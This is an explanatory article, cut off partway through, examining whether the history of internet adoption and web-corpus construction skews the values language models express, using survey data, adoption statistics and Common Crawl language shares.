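# How the history of internet adoption shapes the values language models absorb

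## How could the history of the internet affect a language model's values?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers train on enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the public web. People came to the web at different times and in different numbers. Rich countries came online before poor ones, and inside most countries the young and the well-off came before the old and the poor. Several researchers have concluded that a model's values will lean towards those of the people who wrote most of the web. That may be right, but the conclusion depends on a series of steps, from who had a connection to what a finished chatbot answers, and each step needs its own evidence.

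### How text becomes judgement

Training begins with its largest stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by this task, predicting the likelihood of a token (a character, word or string of characters) from the text around it. The training program gives the model a passage from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the true next token would have received a higher probability. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token, and training lowers the average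 penalty over the corpus.

A model trained this way absorbs values, even though the procedure doesn't refer to them, because the text includes people's judgements. Suppose a corpus contains the question "Is divorce ever justifiable?" a hundred times, followed by yes in seventy cases and no in thirty. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7, so the model does best by reproducing the proportions in the text. If it then always prints its most likely answer, it will say yes every time, even though only 70% of the written answers did.

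Real corpora rarely repeat a question so neatly, so a model has to generalise from related passages such as advice columns, sermons and forum disputes. Its answer also depends on the rest of the prompt. It may answer differently after a paragraph in the style of a parish newsletter than after one in the style of a student paper. A model therefore learns many sets of judgements from its corpus. The argument about internet history mainly concerns the default answer, which a model gives when the prompt names no country, group or viewpoint.

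An overrepresented group skews a corpus's answer to a yes-or-no question only if its members answer differently from everyone else. If a group makes up a share *n* of the population but writes a share *a* of the text, and its members say yes with probability *p* while everyone else does so with probability *r*, the corpus overstates the population's support for yes by (*a* − *n*)(*p* − *r*). In an invented example, a group has 20% of the people and writes 80% of the text, and 70% of its members say yes, compared with 40% of everyone else. Support is then 46% in the population and 64% in the corpus. The formula also assumes that people write what they would tell an interviewer, but people seldom argue online for what everyone around them takes for granted.

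A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, they train it to favour answers that people or other models rated higher. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists among the influences on a model both the internet users who wrote its training data and the crowd workers who give feedback on its answers. Post-training can therefore bring in the values of these workers and of the companies that instruct them, which may differ from those of the people who wrote the web's text.

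### What the surveys measure

Researchers can't observe what a model values, if it values anything, but they can ask it questions and record the positions it takes when a question calls for a judgement of what is good, right or important. Those positions are its expressed values, a term that implies nothing about conviction or experience. Small changes to a question can alter them. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney, describes tests on PaLM, a Google model from 2022, in which whether "God" was capitalised could be enough to change the distribution of answers. In Johnson's example of a question about the importance of family, the model gives "very important" a probability of 84%. Removing the option "not at all important", which the model hardly used, lowers that probability to 75%.

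The most common yardstick is the World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists have repeated in waves since 1981 and which, as Johnson notes, has covered more than 120 countries. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry from the International Household Survey Network, dates the seventh wave from mid-2017 to the end of 2021. The World Values Survey started its eighth in January 2024 and planned it to run until 2026. For the seventh, according to the World Values Survey's own description of the data, interviewers mostly met people face to face, and each national team translated the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. Such a survey reaches people who have never posted a word, which a web corpus by definition does not. (The American team worked by web and telephone, so even the yardstick is not wholly free of the internet.)

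The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the World Values Survey into a map with two axes. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values measures how far people can plan their lives free of obligations to kin. Answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position. "How important is God in your life?" belongs to the first axis and has the highest loading of the ten, 0.70 (a loading measures how closely a question tracks its axis). A question on the second axis, with a loading of 0.44, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. In IHSN's unweighted counts, 39.6% of the 2,596 Americans surveyed in 2017 chose trust and 60.1%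 chose caution.

A model is hard to place on this map. The ten items also include the respondent's happiness, pride in their nationality and readiness to sign a petition, but a model has no nationality and no history of signing petitions. Its answers to these items can only reflect what people write about such things.

The internet's influence on a model's values is hard to separate from the influence of wealth and education. The World Values Survey reports that countries keep fairly stable positions relative to one another on the map, but that as populations become more prosperous and educated, later generations become more secular and self-expressive. Prosperity and education also bring internet access. So if a model's answers are close to those of rich, secular countries, the internet's history could explain it, but so could anything else that rich countries dominate, such as publishing,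 universities or the AI industry. The United States is a useful case for separating these explanations. It is rich and came online early, yet Johnson places it nearer the survival end than Australia or the Nordic countries, and finds it more religious than several of its peers.

### The chain from access to answers

Written out in full, the argument has five links.

| Link | What has to be true | What would break it |
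|---|---|---|
| Access | Some groups came online earlier and in larger numbers, and their values differ from other people's | Users and non-users turn out to hold the same values, or the adoption gap closes before people write most of the text |
| Authorship | The groups with more access also write more of the public text, and their values show in it | A small minority of users, or newspapers, firms and governments, write most of it, whoever else is online |
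| Collection and filtering | The corpus keeps the web's proportions or exaggerates them | Developers' choices of sources and languages swamp the web's own make-up |
| Pretraining | A base model's default answers follow the views most common in its corpus | Models with very different corpora give the same answers |
| Post-training | The base model's leanings survive | Assistants from different base models converge on what raters and company guidelines favour |

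The historical explanation fails if any one link is broken, though the model may still be skewed. For example, if an assistant gives secular, liberal answers because its raters preferred them, the skew has nothing to do with when Nigeria or Norway got broadband. Similarly, proof that a corpus is lopsided establishes the third link but not the last two.

### Early statements of the argument

In a paper published at a computing conference in March 2021, Bender and colleagues warned about the race to build ever larger language models. They argued that the size of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages from eight years of crawling, doesn't make it representative of humanity. Young people and people in developed countries are over-represented because they have more access to the internet, a point they note was also made in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-3. The people who use or write for particular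 sites are a narrower group still. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29; in surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite a study of Twitter that found cases where the company suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them.

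Reddit's users helped determine which web pages OpenAI trained its models on. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus by following links from Reddit, and for GPT-3 it trained a filter to pick out web pages that resembled that corpus. Another widely used collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, dropped any page containing one of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues expected this to remove gay and trans people's own writing along with the pornography. They also pointed out that nobody had measured what else the GPT-3 filter removed.

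"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that each stage of producing training data favours a "hegemonic" viewpoint, and that racist, misogynistic and ageist views would be more common in English training data than in the population. This is the weakest part of the argument, because demographic figures show who wrote the text but not which views it favours. If Reddit's users are mostly under thirty, for example, one could equally predict a corpus more secular and permissive than the American public. The paper is a critical review of other people's studies and includes no experiment that could settle the question.

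Social movements change what people say and which words they use. If developers seldom retrain a model, it may preserve older views, a risk that Bender and colleagues called "value-lock". The web's record of the past also changes. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered new police shootings faster and went back to create and revise articles on old ones.

A year later, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) looked for the effect in a model's output in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*. They started from the same premise, that "Internet access is not equitable, and not all demographics contribute equally", and cited money, literacy, disability and remoteness among the reasons. By their figures, about half the world was online at the time. Even a corpus of the entire internet in every language, they argued, would leave out "large sections of humanity".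 They inferred that the mainstream values of whichever culture dominates the training data would probably influence what the model writes.

Their figures put English at 93% of GPT-3's training data but 44.9% of the web. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of words and the second a share of pages, but a gap that large suggests that OpenAI's selection of text mattered at least as much as who had internet access.

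The researchers chose texts with a clear moral position from countries and languages they knew, and had GPT-3 summarise each one three to five times. GPT-3 summarised a passage of Australian firearms law as a warning about lost liberties. Given a 2015 speech in which Angela Merkel defended the admission of refugees, it produced a call to limit immigration. The researchers compared such shifts with the WVS and judged that many were towards dominant American opinion.

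The paper's comparison with public opinion is loose. For the Merkel speech, it compares the 32% of Americans who thought that immigration increases unemployment with the 49.9% of Germans who disagreed. These figures measure opposite answers, and 32% is not a dominant opinion. Many Germans wanted to limit immigration in 2015, so the output does not necessarily reflect American values. GPT-3 also handled some texts poorly. It garbled Lithuanian and mangled a speech by Malcolm X, even though he was American.

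Johnson later went back to the raw outputs for the thesis and found more mixed results than the 2022 paper suggested. One of six summaries of the firearms law turned it into a defence of gun rights. Of twenty summaries of Merkel's speech, ten changed its values, five stayed close to the original and five were nonsensical or irrelevant. Seven of eight summaries of a United Nations convention on women's rights kept its meaning, although the 2022 paper had described the convention's summaries as leaning "pro-life". Johnson calls the published examples "illustrative, not statistically representative" in the thesis. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), a revised article that followed, still presents the work as evidence that a model can overwrite a text's values "along predictable cultural axes". Nobody can repeat the test, because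 OpenAI was altering GPT-3 during those months and the original version no longer exists.

Even a cleaner count would not have tested the causal claim, because that requires comparing models that differ in little besides their corpora. Johnson and colleagues had one model, whose corpus OpenAI had not released. Johnson's later work on PaLM bears on whether a language model's values resemble American ones. PaLM's answers were closest to those of the United States on single questions, such as freedom versus security or belief in hell, but its answers to the ten items of the Inglehart-Welzel map, taken together, placed it near Spain and Luxembourg.

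## Who came online when, and did they hold different values?

Early papers on the subject documented uneven access to the internet and largely assumed that users and non-users hold different values. The broad history of adoption is easy to establish, but there is less evidence on values, and it supports the argument less than one might expect.

### Thirty years of adoption

Most internet adoption figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, and reach researchers through the World Bank. The World Bank's *Individuals using the Internet (% of population)* starts in 1990 and counts anyone who has gone online in the last three months, from any place and on any device, so someone who looked up a football score on a borrowed phone counts as much as someone who edits Wikipedia every evening.

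The table shows the percentage of the population using the internet. Figures up to 2017 are from the October 2019 edition of the World Bank's series. The 2024 figures are from *Mapped* (2026), a summary of the April 2026 update by the map website Mappr. The summary gives an average for North America but no separate figure for the United States.

| | 1996 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
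| United States | 16 | 43 | 68 | 72 | 87 | 94 (North America) |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 95 | 96 |
| France | 3 | 14 | 43 | 77 | 81 | 88 |
| China | 0.01 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 34 | 54 | 92 |
| India | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 34 | 65 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.07 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 25 | 34 |

In 2000 an American was about eighty times as likely to be online as an Indian. China reached the level America had in 2000 around 2012. India reached it between 2018, when 20% of Indians were online according to the data website Visual Capitalist, and 2022, when more than half were. Sub-Saharan Africa had not reached it by 2024.

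Because rich countries came online earlier, most early internet users lived in them. In 2000, 30.5% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 1.4% of people elsewhere. High-income countries hold about a sixth of the world's people, so roughly four in five internet users lived there. By 2017 the rates were 85% and 43%, and fewer than three in ten users lived in high-income countries.

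These series are more reliable for broad trends than for single years. The 2019 edition put India at 34% in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with 20% in 2018. It also put Uganda at 24% in 2017, while the April 2026 update has 9% for 2024, a drop that almost certainly reflects a corrected estimate rather than a fall in use. In the American series, use falls from 75% in 2007 to 70% in 2011, then rises eleven points between 2015 and 2016. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) put use among American adults at 89% in 2015, when the World Bank's figure for the whole population was 75%. The inclusion of children in the World Bank's figure is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

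Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2025), which republishes the series, includes the World Bank's warning that data quality varies between countries and that telephone and internet companies were long the main source. These companies know how many subscriptions they sell, but not how many people use each one. Household surveys are better, but ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) explains that relatively few countries pay for them and that results can take two years or more to appear. ITU therefore models the missing years. It projects each country's figure for the current year from the country's own growth and the growth of countries with similar levels of use.

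### Who is still offline

ITU (2026) estimated in November 2026 that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, were using the internet and 2 billion were not.

| Group | Online in 2026 | Comparison group | Online in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | Low-income countries | 32% |
| Men | 79% | Women | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% | Everyone else | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% | Rural residents | 63% |

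ITU's *Internet use continues to grow, but universality remains elusive* (2024) put the share of people online in low-income countries at 27%. The 2025 edition put it at 23%, and the 2026 edition at 32%. Internet use probably didn't collapse and then surge as these figures suggest. ITU recalculates earlier years whenever countries send new data. For example, it first put the number of people online worldwide in 2024 at 5.5 billion and later at 5.8 billion. It also estimated in 2024 that internet use in low-income countries was growing by 8.5% a year, which would have raised 23% only to 25% by 2026. Most of the rise to 32% must therefore have another cause, such as new survey data or countries moving between income groups. ITU's 2026 announcement revises the world total for 2025 but gives no revised figure for low-income countries, so the three percentages can't be treated as a trend.

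The gap between urban and rural internet use needs the same caution. ITU reports that it narrowed, and it may have, but the urban rate dropped from 85% in the 2025 edition to 82% in the 2026 edition, and a real drop of that size in one year is hard to believe.

ITU's gender parity score is the percentage of women online divided by the percentage of men, and ITU treats anything from 0.98 to 1.02 as parity. According to ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap*, the world score was 0.92 in both 2019 and 2025. In the 2026 estimates it is 0.94. Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States (most of the former Soviet Union) had reached parity by 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, Africa's score rose from 0.70 to 0.78, the Arab States stayed at 0.86, and Asia-Pacific fell from 0.92 to 0.91.

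Men tend to get online first where access is scarce, and women catch up as it spreads. According to Mappr's summary, the gap is ten percentage points in India and fourteen in Egypt. But small island states have had parity since 2019, even though less than two-thirds of their people are online. In the Maldives, 96% of women use the internet but only 76% of men, which Mappr attributes to the many male migrant workers there.

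The gaps are widest in the poorest countries. In ITU's 2025 estimates, people aged 15 to 24 in low-income countries were 1.9 times as likely to be online as everyone else there, while in high-income countries they were only 5% more likely. In low-income countries, 14% of rural people used the internet, little more than a third of the urban rate. Internet users in poor countries are therefore much less representative of their populations than those in rich countries, and are disproportionately young, urban and male. Low-income countries also have only 0.6 fixed broadband subscriptions per hundred people, compared with 39 in high-income countries, which probably affects who writes online as well as who reads.

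### How much skew can access produce?

Survey researchers have a formula for the error that comes from hearing only from people who are online. Let *p* be the share of a population that uses the internet, and let *v* be the average answer to some question, such as the percentage who think divorce is justifiable. The population's average is a weighted mix of the two groups:

*v*(population) = *p* · *v*(online) + (1 − *p*) · *v*(offline)

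Subtracting this from the online average gives the coverage error:

*v*(online) − *v*(population) = (1 − *p*) · (*v*(online) − *v*(offline))

This is the earlier formula for overrepresented groups, applied to the case where internet users write all the text and each writes the same amount. The error is the share of people left out multiplied by how much they differ from the people included.

Suppose users and non-users differ by 20 points on the divorce question. In a country with 32% of its people online, which is the average for low-income countries, the average answer among users differs from the population's by 0.68 × 20 = 13.6 points. In a country with 93% online, the error is 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 points, about a tenth as large.

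The formula also applies to the past. Pew's telephone surveys found 14% of American adults online in 1996 and 89% in 2015. If online and offline adults had differed by a constant 20 points, the error would have shrunk from 17.2 points to 2.2. But Pew notes that as the offline population shrinks, it becomes less like everyone else demographically, because the people who remain are increasingly old and poor. If the difference grows as a result, it could cancel part of the benefit of wider access.

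Uneven access between countries also makes internet users unrepresentative of the world, even if users and non-users within each country agree perfectly. In 2000 about 81% of internet users lived in high-income countries, which had about 17% of the world's people. If people in those countries differed from everyone else by 20 points on some question, the average internet user would have been almost 13 points away from the average person. The same calculation for 2017 gives a little over 2 points. The argument from access therefore depends heavily on the age of the text, since a corpus written by a random sample of internet users would have been strongly skewed in 2000 and mildly skewed in 2017.

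The gender gap in access, by contrast, has little effect on the average views of people online. With 79% of men and 74% of women online, and equal numbers of each in the population, women make up 48.4% of users. A 20-point disagreement between the sexes would therefore move the online average by a third of a point. Even in Africa, where women are online at 0.78 times the rate of men, it would move the average by only 1.2 points. Women in the Americas are online at the same rate as men, yet in Pew's 2016 figures men were two-thirds of Reddit's American users. If a corpus leans towards men's views, the cause is more likely to be who uses and writes for particular sites than who has internet access.

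The 20-point difference in all of these examples is invented. Whether there is a real difference, and how large it is, depends on the question and the country.

### Adding the people offline

Pew measured the error directly in the United States in 2014 and 2015, using its American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults first recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. Most members answered questionnaires on the web. The rest, about 18% after weighting, answered by post because they had no internet connection, had no email address or would not share one with Pew. Pew calculated each of 406 survey results twice, once from the whole panel and once from the web respondents alone, and weighted both samples to match the demographics of American adults.

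Leaving out the postal respondents changed very little. In 279 of the 406 cases, the results with and without them were within a point of each other. Only nine differed by five points or more, and all nine were about technology. The largest difference, 13 points, was in the share of people who go online every day. Most differences of three or four points were on topics such as bank accounts, passports, disabilities and knowledge of the news.

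The two groups of respondents were nevertheless quite unlike each other. These are their characteristics before weighting:

| | Web respondents | Postal respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 24% | 56% |
| High school education or less | 14% | 49% |
| Family income under $20,000 | 10% | 42% |
| Attend religious services at least weekly | 34% | 46% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no particular religion | 23% | 12% |
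| Conservative | 33% | 42% |
| Liberal | 29% | 19% |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 42% | 37% |

The people Pew could reach online were more secular and more liberal than those it surveyed by mail, which fits the argument about language models. But they were also slightly more Republican, which doesn't fit it. The mail group also had a larger share of Black Americans (16% against 6%). So offline people were more conservative in how they described themselves, but not in the party they favoured.

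Such differences produce small errors mainly because the postal group is small. Since that group is 18% of the population, a nine-point gap in the share of conservatives moves the national figure by only 1.6 points, even without weighting. The 406 comparisons are therefore reassuring for pollsters but weak evidence that users and non-users think alike.

Weighting then removes some of the remaining difference. It gives more influence to web respondents who demographically resemble the missing people, so pensioners who are online stand in for pensioners who are not. This appears to work well for politics. On a ten-question index of ideological consistency, 37% of web respondents over 65 were consistently or mostly conservative, compared with 38% of everyone over 65 in the panel. Demographics therefore seem to account for much of the political difference between people who are online and people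 who are not. However, Pew's comparison can't separate the effects of age, education and income, and it could easily miss a difference that demographics don't explain. If two otherwise identical people, one online and one not, typically differed by five points, the national result would change by less than one point.

Religion among older Americans is the clearest case where demographics fail to account for the difference. Among respondents over 65, 38% of those surveyed online were interested in reading the Bible, compared with 48% when postal respondents were included. Including postal respondents also lowered daily internet use in this age group from 74% to 39%, so they must have made up about half of it. The ten-point rise therefore means that interest in reading the Bible was roughly 20 points higher among postal respondents than among web respondents. Among adults under 30, almost all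 of whom were online, the figure was 29% with or without the postal respondents.

For language models, the unweighted differences matter more than the weighted ones. A pollster can give online pensioners extra weight to make up for those missing from the sample. Developers who collect web text seldom know its writers' ages or education, so they can't correct for them in the same way. If educated people are more secular and write more of the web, the corpus will lean secular whether or not the internet influenced their beliefs. The weighted comparison still matters for the historical explanation, because if age and education account for most of the difference, a corpus of printed books might lean the same way.

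Pew's study has two relevant limits. About half of the postal respondents used the internet, so the comparison probably understates the difference between users and non-users. More importantly, the study describes a country where nine in ten adults were already online. In a country with a third online, most people are left out, and the users are a young, urban minority who may not represent their grandparents in the villages well. The American result can't be applied to such a country, where the coverage formula allows the largest errors.

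### Does the internet attract people with certain values, or change them?

Comparing internet users with non-users at a single point in time can't show why they differ. People who were already secular, liberal or distrustful may have gone online sooner (selection), or being online may have changed them (influence). The best way to separate the two is to find cases where people got access for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

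*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines data on the expansion of 3G, the first widespread form of mobile broadband, with Gallup World Poll interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. It relates people's opinions to 3G coverage in their region rather than to their own internet use. Because a resident doesn't decide when 3G arrives in a region, this method avoids comparing people who chose to go online with people who chose not to.

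"3G Internet and Confidence in Government" found that more mobile broadband access lowered approval of the government on average. The effect appeared only where the internet was uncensored, and it was stronger where the government censored newspapers and broadcasters. Phone companies may build first in places that are changing for other reasons, such as economic growth, but this is less likely to explain the result, because there is no obvious reason growth would affect opinion only where people can read freely online. Mobile internet seems to lower approval by exposing people to information about corruption. After revelations such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose in regions with 3G.

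Guriev and colleagues report that the effect was reversed in the few countries with the least corruption. In Europe, the expansion of mobile broadband reduced the vote for governing parties and increased it for anti-establishment populists, but not for other opposition parties.

So being online changes some opinions, and selection can't be the full explanation. But the study measured approval of governments, and people can stop approving of a president without changing their minds about God, divorce or the duties of children. The study also provides little evidence that a single online culture draws everyone towards the same views, since better access lowered approval in some countries and raised it in others.

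Whether selection or influence is stronger matters for predicting what the 2 billion people still offline will write once they connect. If users differ from non-users mainly because of selection, newcomers will bring their present values, and opinion online will move closer to world opinion as they connect. If internet use itself changes people's values, surveys of today's non-users will be a poor guide. The 3G results suggest that going online will cause some change in newcomers' trust in government, and that the direction will depend on how corrupt their government is and whether it censors the internet.

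## Whose writing ended up in the training data?

Most people with an internet connection never write anything that reaches a pretraining corpus. Wikipedia, which developers use to train many language models (Pew Research Center, 2026), is an extreme case. Nearly 250,000 volunteers, or about one internet user in 25,000, write, edit and check its 65 million articles, according to *Wikipedia marks 25 years as Africa’s digital knowledge footprint grows*, a January 2026 story by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC.

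Public writing can also fail to reach the training data if a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) doesn't find it or a developer's filters reject it. The reasons may be unrelated to when its writers came online.

### Who writes public text

In a 2011 survey of Wikipedia's editors, 20% lived in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia. India, with 3%, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America, according to Wikipedia. Even if every German had been online, Germans would have made up only about 4% of internet users at the time, so internet access alone can't explain Germany's 12%. The rest of its share comes from an authorship gap, a difference between groups in how much public text they write once they are online.

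Wikipedia's shortage of women is also mostly among the people who write it. A 2013 study estimated that men made up 84% of the English edition's editors in 2008, even after correcting for who tends to answer surveys. These surveys are old, and Wikipedia may have changed since, but much of its text dates from those years.

Reddit has a larger and less unusual group of authors. By its own count, it had more than 493 million weekly users in March 2026, and its past and present users had written over 25 billion posts and comments. About 200 million of the weekly users were in the United States, according to Reddit's *Q1 26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Americans therefore made up roughly 40% of Reddit's weekly users, compared with about 5% of the world's internet users.

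Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) surveyed 5,022 US adults. According to JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, it found that 29% of men and 23% of women use Reddit, as do 27% of the most educated group and 15% of those with no more than a high school education. Other accounts of the survey give a much wider gap between men and women, so it is unclear whether Reddit has become less male since 2016. All of these figures count people who visit the site, and those who post may be a narrower group.

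Encyclopedia editors and forum users write only a small part of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most training corpora, and ranked the sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. The highest-ranked 0.001% of sites, including WordPress.org, Harvard and the European Union, hold 2.7% of the pages, while the lowest-ranked 99% hold 70.5%. These lower-ranked sites mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon.

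If most web pages are like a hair salon's website, which is unlikely to contain views on whether divorce is justifiable, then a model learns moral judgements from a small part of the corpus. The people who wrote that part may not resemble those who wrote the rest. Nearly all the available evidence consists of page counts by country or language, which can't show who wrote the part containing moral judgements.

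Some of the training data comes from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a 2026 paper on a collection of state media articles, measured how much of FineWeb, a large English corpus built from Common Crawl, came from these outlets. In the crawls from 2013 to 2015 and from 2019 to 2020, the share was between 0.2% and 0.5% of pages. The paper classes between 27% and 45% of the state media pages in the earlier crawls as coming from government-controlled outlets rather than editorially independent ones, and between 58% and 69% in the later crawls. State media's overall share is small, but government news agencies write about politics every day, unlike many of the other sites in the corpus.

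### Where newer users write

Many people who came online in the past fifteen years have only ever used the internet on a phone. They write in messaging apps such as WhatsApp and WeChat, or they post videos. A crawler can't access a private chat or a post behind a login, and it doesn't collect the speech in a video. A country can therefore come online without adding much text to the archive.

China shows how large the effect may be. About 92% of its people were online in 2024, and they made up more than a fifth of the world's internet users. But *M-GATE*, a test of models' language skills (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), reports that Chinese accounts for only 5.0% of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl. Japanese, with about a ninth as many speakers, accounts for 5.7%. Getting the remaining 8% of Chinese people online would hardly change the Chinese share.

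Common Crawl may contain little Chinese because Chinese people write little on the open web, or because it misses what they write. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that Chinese makes up 19% of all web pages and English 20%. If so, Common Crawl misses most of the Chinese web. But OBDILCI puts Chinese at only 2.8% of pages on the million most visited sites, a list that it considers biased towards European languages. Nobody can count the whole web, and some of OBDILCI's figures are estimates, so we don't know which explanation is right. The effect on a model is similar either way, because it doesn't learn from posts on closed platforms such as WeChat or from pages the crawler never found.

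In India, more than half a billion people came online between 2018 and 2024, most of them on phones. Tamil, with 85 million speakers worldwide, accounts for 0.049% of the pages in the March 2026 crawl, and Assamese, with 24 million, for 0.004%. OBDILCI estimates that Hindi makes up 3.8% of the whole web and 0.75% of the most visited sites. These figures understate how much Indians write, because many write in English, as educated Indians have done since before the internet. But Indians who write fluent English are better educated than most, so their writing doesn't represent Indians as a whole.

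### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes a new sample of the web roughly every month. The June 2026 sample held 2.10 billion pages. Common Crawl's crawler starts from a list of known addresses and follows links. According to the organisation, the list has included the home pages of the most prominent sites and, to widen coverage, three million addresses in 130 less common languages. The crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. It also requests the English version of a page when there is one, so a Prague hotel with a Czech and an English version of its website may send the English one.

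The archive's make-up depends heavily on such choices. Common Crawl's own statistics give the percentage of pages on each region's domains, such as .de and .fr for Europe:

| | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 80.4 | 61.3 | 76.5 | 54.5 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Europe | 4.8 | 22.8 | 4.7 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| Asia | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
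| South America | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Africa | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The European share of pages fell between 2012 and 2015 and recovered by 2018, which must have been due to changes in which sites the crawler visited. Similarly, the share of pages on British domains fell from 1.75% in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023 and rose to 2.09% in 2024. Such swings can be larger than adoption could cause in so short a time. They also affect models, because developers build corpora from particular crawls. Pages on .edu, .gov and .mil domains, which belong almost entirely to American institutions, made up 5% of the total in 2015 and 1.3% in 2026.

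The longer trend does agree with the history of adoption. Asia's and South America's shares have each grown about sixfold since 2009. Africa's has grown twentyfold, but only to 0.6%, on a continent with nearly a fifth of the world's people. (Many African and Asian sites use .com, so the true shares are higher.)

Language gives another view of the same archive. The first two columns of figures here are from Burkert and colleagues, and the third divides one by the other:

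| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages, March 2026 (%) | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 5.1 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 4.6 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 2.7 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 | 1.5 |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.8 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.5 |
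| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

English has by far the most pages, but it has fewer per speaker than Czech, Polish, Japanese or German, partly because most English speakers learned it as a second language and may write mainly in their first. Korean does not fit the argument from adoption well. South Korea was among the first countries where most homes had broadband, yet Korean has about a fifth as many pages per speaker as Polish. North Koreans' near-total lack of internet access explains part of the difference, but far from all of it.

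Automatic language detection adds some error, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages with other scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Still, nothing suggests that this error could account for a difference of twentyfold or more between German and Arabic. The shares in the July 2026 crawl are nearly the same, with English at 40.6% and Arabic at 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). The paper also shows that a language's share need not follow its number of speakers, since Persian, at 0.70%, has more pages than Arabic.

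Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and in 2024 it began asking volunteers to suggest sites in other languages. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that by September 2025, 67 people had sent in 266 contributions with just over 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is small compared with an archive of billions of pages.

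Developers then add a bias of their own by sharing and reusing datasets that are even more English than Common Crawl. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compared Common Crawl with the datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and training data. English made up 42% of Common Crawl's pages, Chinese 5.6% and Arabic 0.7%. On Hugging Face, English-only datasets made up 57% of the total volume, Chinese ones 1.0% and Arabic ones 0.2%. Datasets that mix English with other languages made up another 30%. Adding languages only partly helps. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found that it increased the number of places a dataset covers without balancing the coverage among them.

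### What the filters keep

Raw web crawls are full of navigation menus, spam and duplicates, so developers discard most of the material. They need some rule for what counts as good text, and several of the best-known rules rely on the taste of people who were online early.

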